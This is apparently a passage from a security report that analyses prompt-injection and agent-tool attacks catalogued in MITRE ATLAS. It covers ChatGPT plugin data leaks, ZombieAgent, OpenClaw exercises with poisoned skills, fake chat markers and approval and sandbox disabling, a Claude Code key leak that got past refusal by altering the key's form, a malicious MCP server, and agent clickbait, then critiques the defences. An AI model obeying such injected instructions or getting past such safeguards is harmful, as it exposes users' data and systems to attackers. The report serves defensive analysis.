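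### How far prompt injection resembles code injection

People often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on websites that paste what a visitor types into database commands. By typing a quotation mark followed by some SQL, the language of databases, a visitor can add commands to the site's own. Semantic Kernel's filter had the same flaw, with Python in place of SQL, and Microsoft makes the same comparison. INCIBE lists the gpt_academic flaw under Code Injection, a standard category of software weakness. If the comparison holds, developers already know the defense, which is to treat a model's output as untrusted input, like text typed by a stranger.

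David C calls the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection dangerous. SQL injection can be fixed with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never treats the text as a command. A model has no such separation, so David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed in the same way. He suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf.

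I think both arguments are right, but they apply to different points in the chain. David C is discussing the text that goes into the model, where there is no fix, while Microsoft is discussing the output that goes from the model to an interpreter, where established fixes work. Microsoft's patch stops Python from running the city's name as code without changing the model, though an attacker can still make the hotel agent search for a nonsense city. The patch also doesn't stop injected instructions from making an agent misuse a tool without running any code.

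MathGPT is harder to fix because its model was supposed to write code, so there was no data to keep apart from the commands. Any product that runs model-written programs, including today's coding agents, has this problem. For such products, David C advises limiting the damage with safeguards that don't depend on a model, and not using a language model at all if the remaining risk is too high.

A security flaw can do harm for years even when a fix is known. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but according to David C, attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves.

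### Defences at the interpreter

The simplest defence is not to evaluate the model's output. A hotel search only has to compare two pieces of text, which ordinary Python can do without `eval`. Microsoft kept the filter expressions but now allows only approved functions and approved operations, such as comparisons and arithmetic. The only name an expression can use on its own is that of the record it is checking, such as `x`. Microsoft also blocks the known routes through Python's classes. The old list of forbidden names failed because Python offers too many ways to reach a dangerous function. Scanners miss malicious pickles for much the same reason.

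A tool's arguments need checking even when the tool doesn't run them as code. Semantic Kernel had a second flaw, in a plugin that ran model-written Python in an isolated cloud container. The developers had accidentally let the model call a function that copied files from the container to the host computer, and the model could choose the destination. An injected prompt could make the model write a malicious script in the container and copy it to the host's Windows Startup folder, where it would run the next time the user signed in. Microsoft removed the function from the model's tools and added a check that restricts the destination to permitted folders.

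Microsoft maps this second attack to prompt injection followed by Obtain Capabilities, an ATLAS technique for acquiring tools before an attack. AI Agent Tool Invocation would fit better.

A product like MathGPT needs a sandbox, and Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* describes two kinds. ChatGPT's data analysis feature runs code in a container on a server, while its Canvas feature uses WebAssembly, a lightweight environment inside the user's browser with restricted access to files. A sandbox would have protected MathGPT's key only if the key was kept outside it, and MathGPT would also have needed a time limit to stop the endless loop. A sandbox can also fail if the functions that move files in and out of it are insecure, as the Startup folder attack shows.

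Lena's web page needed to escape its output, which means replacing characters that have a special meaning in HTML, such as angle brackets, with codes that the browser shows as ordinary characters. The escaping method has to suit the destination, because text that is harmless on a web page can still be dangerous in a database command. Making the session cookie unreadable to scripts would have kept it from the researchers, but a script could still have acted on the page while the support agent was logged in.

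Developers also have to find where a model's output reaches an interpreter. *Agent Audit* (2026) presents a tool that treats function arguments and model responses as untrusted and traces them through each function's code. The tool warns the developer if this data can reach `eval`, a shell command or a database query, and lowers its confidence in the warning if the code checks the data first. These checks include `isinstance`, which tests a value's data type. The malicious city would have passed a test for text, just as "Paris" did, so a low-confidence warning can still point to a serious flaw.

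*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes tracking untrusted text while an agent runs, using labels that stay with the text as the program copies and joins it. The design is untested. One difficulty is that the model's answer is new text, so the labels on its input don't carry over automatically. The safe rule is to label the whole answer untrusted if anything the model read was untrusted.

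## ChatGPT plugins, OpenClaw and Claude Code: instructions that operate an agent's tools

Microsoft's patch protected the hotel agent's interpreter, but attackers could still misuse the agent's tools through injected instructions. An early demonstration of AI Agent Tool Invocation used ChatGPT's plugins.

### A web page that leaked a conversation

In May 2023, the security blog Embrace the Red showed that a web page could leak a ChatGPT user's conversation (AML.CS0021). The researcher put a malicious prompt on a public page. When a user's question made ChatGPT fetch the page with WebPilot, a plugin for reading websites, ChatGPT followed the prompt (indirect prompt injection).

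The prompt made ChatGPT add an image to its answer, with an address that pointed to the researcher's server and contained the user's conversation. ChatGPT displays images automatically, so it requested the address and the server received the conversation. The researchers who attacked Lenovo's chatbot also sent stolen data out through an image, but they needed a script to read the cookie first. This attack didn't need a script in the user's browser because the conversation was already part of the model's input.

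The same kind of prompt could also trigger a second plugin. In the demonstration, text that WebPilot had fetched made ChatGPT call Expedia's travel plugin, though the user hadn't asked for it. MITRE doesn't report that the plugin booked anything, but a plugin that could spend money or send messages would have been vulnerable to the same attack.

### What has changed since 2023

OpenAI later stopped ChatGPT from building or altering web addresses, so it could no longer write a conversation into one. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Radware got around this control in an exercise called ZombieAgent (AML.CS0066). They gave ChatGPT a list of ready-made addresses, each standing for one character, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen data by opening them one at a time, without altering any of them.

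Radware emailed the prompt to a Gmail inbox connected to ChatGPT, so the user no longer had to visit a malicious page. The text was too small or too pale to notice. When the user asked for something ordinary, such as a summary of the inbox, ChatGPT read the email and followed the prompt. The requests to Radware's server came from OpenAI's computers, so a company watching its own network wouldn't have seen them.

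The researchers also made ChatGPT save malicious instructions in its memory, which would affect later conversations. Finally, they had it collect addresses from the user's mailbox and send the prompt to those contacts, whose agents might follow it.

Agents can now control physical devices too. In the exercise against Gemini, the text in the calendar invitation could delete events, control the lights and boiler in a connected home, and start a Zoom call that streamed the victim's video to the researchers. MITRE's current description of AI Agent Tool Invocation mentions links that open another app on the device, possibly without the usual confirmation request, and the Zoom call looks like an example.

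OpenAI's control made stealing data through web addresses slower and more awkward. But an injected prompt can now do far more than it could with the WebPilot and Expedia plugins, so the overall risk has probably grown.

### OpenClaw: four exercises in ten days

OpenClaw, formerly called ClawdBot, is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps. It can browse the web and run shell commands. Users can add skills, which are packages of instructions and other files for particular tasks.

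MITRE investigated OpenClaw in February 2026. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, reports that the team mapped the attacks to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint techniques" that adversaries rely on. All four OpenClaw cases in ATLAS are researchers' exercises, although Sundar calls the events incidents.

| Case | Date in 2026 | Way in | Steps tagged Execution |
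|---|---|---|---|
| AML.CS0048 | 25 January | Control panels open to the internet | Indirect prompt injection |
| AML.CS0049 | 26 January | A poisoned skill | Poisoned AI Agent Tool; Indirect prompt injection |
| AML.CS0050 | 1 February | A malicious link | Malicious Link; Command and Scripting Interpreter |
| AML.CS0051 | 3 February | A web page that the agent summarised | Indirect prompt injection; AI Agent Tool Invocation; Direct prompt injection |

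Three of the four cases involve prompt injection, and all four involve running shell commands, so the shell is the obvious place to put a defence.

The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly carried out the first two exercises. In the first, O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels on the public internet, some with no login. The panels exposed passwords and access keys for services such as Slack and Telegram. O'Reilly could also type requests to the agent, which ran shell commands in reply, in at least one case with full administrator rights inside its container. MITRE tags these requests as Indirect prompt injection, which must be a mistake, because it defines Direct injection as typing a prompt as a user.

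For the second exercise, O'Reilly published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" on ClawdHub, a site for sharing skills, and used a script to inflate its download count. One of its files contained a prompt to run a shell command that contacted O'Reilly's server. ClawdHub didn't display all of a skill's files, so users couldn't easily check them. In the first eight hours, 16 people downloaded and ran the skill. In MITRE's account, the skill ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for approval before running the command. O'Reilly had chosen a web address that looked like ClawdHub's so that users would be more likely to approve the command.

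In the fourth exercise, the security company HiddenLayer targeted users who asked OpenClaw to summarise a web page. The page contained copies of the markers that OpenClaw uses to separate tool results from user messages, followed by a fake user message approving a command and fake model reasoning that ended in a decision to run it. David C's point that markers are only more tokens applies here, since anyone who knows the markers can type them.

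OpenClaw ran the command, which fetched a script. The script added instructions to a file that OpenClaw includes in its system prompt. After that, whenever the user said hello, OpenClaw fetched a list of tasks from HiddenLayer's server and carried them out. MITRE tags the use of the altered system prompt as Direct, but Triggered would fit better because the user's greeting activated the instructions.

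### How a link could reach the agent

The third exercise, by the security company DepthFirst, exploited a flaw in OpenClaw's ordinary software (CVE-2026-25253) rather than tricking a language model. The victim only had to click a link.

The link led to a web page with a script that opened OpenClaw's control panel in the background and gave it the address of DepthFirst's server. The panel connected without checking the address and sent its access token to the server. The token alone wasn't enough, because OpenClaw's gateway, the program that passes requests to the agent, was meant to be reachable only from the user's own computer. But the script ran in the victim's browser on that computer, and the gateway didn't check which website a connection came from.

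The script logged in with the token and turned off the setting that asks the user before running dangerous commands. It then turned off the sandbox and ran a command directly on the computer. Approval and sandboxing are two of the main protections for an agent, but anyone with the token could turn off both. They would have been much stronger if changing them had required something besides the token, such as the user's password.

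### OpenClaw's own version of the tactic

In their threat model, OpenClaw's developers list four threats under AML.TA0005: direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, tool argument injection and exec approval bypass. The first two match ATLAS sub-techniques. The third has no ATLAS entry of its own, but the malicious city name in the hotel search is an example of it. The fourth is running commands without the user's required approval. In the DepthFirst case, MITRE classifies switching off the approval setting under Defense Evasion rather than Execution.

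This list is in some ways more practical for developers than ATLAS's, because it includes the tool's arguments and the approval step, where they can add checks. However, at least under this tactic, it leaves out malicious links and poisoned skills, both of which researchers used against OpenClaw.

### Claude Code and the secrets in a GitHub workflow

GitHub, the main site for hosting code, lets developers set up workflows that run automatically when something happens in a project. Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action adds Claude to such a workflow, where it can respond to bug reports, proposed changes and comments. On a public project, strangers can write many of these messages. The workflow may also hold secrets, such as the API key to which Claude's use is billed.

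In a test workflow, Microsoft's security researchers showed that a stranger's text could make Claude reveal that key (AML.CS0067). They presented their prompt as a compliance review. Claude followed it (Indirect prompt injection) and used its file-reading tool to read the key (AI Agent Tool Invocation). Coding agents routinely read files, and Claude didn't need to run a command or script to do it.

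Claude's shell commands ran in a sandbox with secrets removed, but its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could still reach the key. Claude would normally refuse to print a recognisable key, and GitHub scans for them. The researchers got past both checks by asking for the key in a slightly altered form that they could easily reverse. How an attacker would collect the key depended on which tools the project's owner had allowed.

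Microsoft reported the problem to Anthropic on 29 April 2026. Anthropic fixed it on 5 May, in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code, by stopping the tool from reading the sensitive system files. This closes the route that Microsoft found, but Claude still has to read strangers' comments to do its job, so any other secret its tools can reach needs its own protection.

### Poisoned tools, bait for agents and agents that attackers launch

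Poisoned AI Agent Tool covers cases where the tool itself is malicious. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, programs that supply tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to other software. In 2025, someone published an MCP server called `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages (AML.CS0053). It appeared to come from Postmark, an email delivery company that hadn't claimed the name on npm.

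The first versions were harmless, and the package reached more than 1,000 downloads a week. Version 1.0.16 then added the impostor's address as a hidden recipient of every email the tool sent. This real attack didn't need prompt injection, because the agent correctly asked the tool to send an email and the tool's own code added the recipient. Even a user who approved every email would have seen nothing wrong if the approval screen showed only the agent's request.

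A tool's description can also contain malicious instructions. In an exercise by the security company Invariant Labs (AML.CS0054), the description included instructions for the agent to read files containing passwords and keys, and to put their contents in an unnecessary field when it called the tool. MITRE warns that a poisoned description can also change how an agent uses a different, trusted tool, because agents often receive the descriptions of all their tools at once. This may work even if the user never calls the poisoned tool.

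In the case study for AI Agent Clickbait, the "Are you a computer?" page adapts ClickFix, a trick in which attackers use a website to persuade people to paste a malicious command into their own computer (AML.CS0055). When Claude clicked the button, the page copied a command to the clipboard. Claude then followed the page's instructions to open a terminal, paste the command and press return. The command downloaded a script that opened the calculator.

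ClickFix worked on people before it worked on agents, so Zenity, which contributed to the ATLAS entry, exaggerates when it describes agent clickbait as a new class of attack that traditional cybersecurity models don't include. Still, a page designed for agents can use text that would make a person suspicious, and an attacker can test the page on the model the victim uses.

In Deploy AI Agent, the attacker can start a new agent instead of taking over one the victim already uses. The tampered extension in the Amazon Q case (AML.CS0047) was written to do this. MITRE notes that an agent that chooses its own way to a goal is harder for the attacker to control than a script.

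The Amazon Q attack failed because a syntax error stopped the malicious code from executing, and it affected no customers' systems. MITRE nevertheless labels Deploy AI Agent as Realized and lists the agent's launch and the deletion of files as if they had happened. The case shows only that a real attacker tried the technique and got the malicious code into a released product.

### How often injections succeed

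MITRE gives no success rate for any of these attacks. An exercise shows that an attack worked at least once, but failed attempts usually go unrecorded. O'Reilly's figure of 16 users likewise leaves out people who downloaded the skill and refused to run the command.

Some of the attacks with poisoned chat templates failed in the experiments by Fogel and colleagues, and the results suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal. But the experiments used small models that people can run on their own computers, and the template put the instruction at the very top of the prompt. Attack success rates could be very different, and are probably lower, for a leading commercial agent reading a malicious web page.

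Even a low success rate can be dangerous because attackers can try again. If each injected email independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In practice, when one email fails, similar ones will often fail too, so the true figure would be lower. But an attacker could also vary the wording, which is a good reason not to rely on the model alone.

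### MITRE's defences and their gaps

Of the seven MITRE mitigations that deal with agents' tools and permissions, three limit permissions. An agent should have only the access its task requires, an agent acting for a user should have no more access than that user, and a shared tool should have no more than the agent calling it. These limits reduce the damage an attack can do, but they can't remove access that the task needs. An assistant that summarises email has to read email, and ZombieAgent used access that the user had deliberately granted. It is often easier to remove a way of sending data out, because the same assistant may not need to open web addresses or send messages.

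Separating components means running tools in sandboxes, limiting their network access and restricting how often an agent can call them. Claude Code had a sandbox, but it didn't cover the file-reading tool. OpenClaw's sandbox covered shell commands until DepthFirst's script turned it off. A sandbox has to include every tool that can reach something valuable, and the agent's own settings shouldn't be able to disable it. A sandbox wouldn't have stopped `postmark-mcp`, though, because that tool needed to send email to do its normal job.

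Validation means checking a tool's inputs and outputs, which MITRE recommends doing outside the agent. It works well when the correct form is known, as with a list of permitted recipients or folders, but less well on ordinary language, where a malicious instruction can look like any other sentence. GitHub's scanner missed the altered key, and OpenAI's control on addresses missed Radware's list. Validation can block some of the harmful actions that follow a prompt injection, but MITRE is too optimistic in saying that it can prevent the injection itself.

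Human approval can stop an attack just before it does harm, but only if the person understands what they are approving. O'Reilly's misleading web address shows how little useful information an approval request may contain. Frequent requests also take time and encourage people to click without reading. MITRE sensibly suggests matching the amount of approval to the possible consequences, so that an agent can read a public page without approval but always needs it to delete files. In an automated GitHub workflow, nobody may be available to give approval.

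The remaining mitigation restricts an agent's tools after the agent reads untrusted text. It is the most promising of the seven because it doesn't depend on recognising the malicious instruction. However, the restriction has to last beyond the agent's next reply, because an attacker can write instructions that take effect only after a later message, as the researchers did with Gemini by using "Thanks" as the trigger. Instructions saved in memory can take effect even later.

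ATLAS links none of the seven mitigations to Poisoned AI Agent Tool, AI Agent Clickbait or Deploy AI Agent. Some would clearly help. For example, requiring approval before Claude opened the terminal could have stopped the clickbait attack. A security team that looks up only the mitigations linked to these techniques would miss them.
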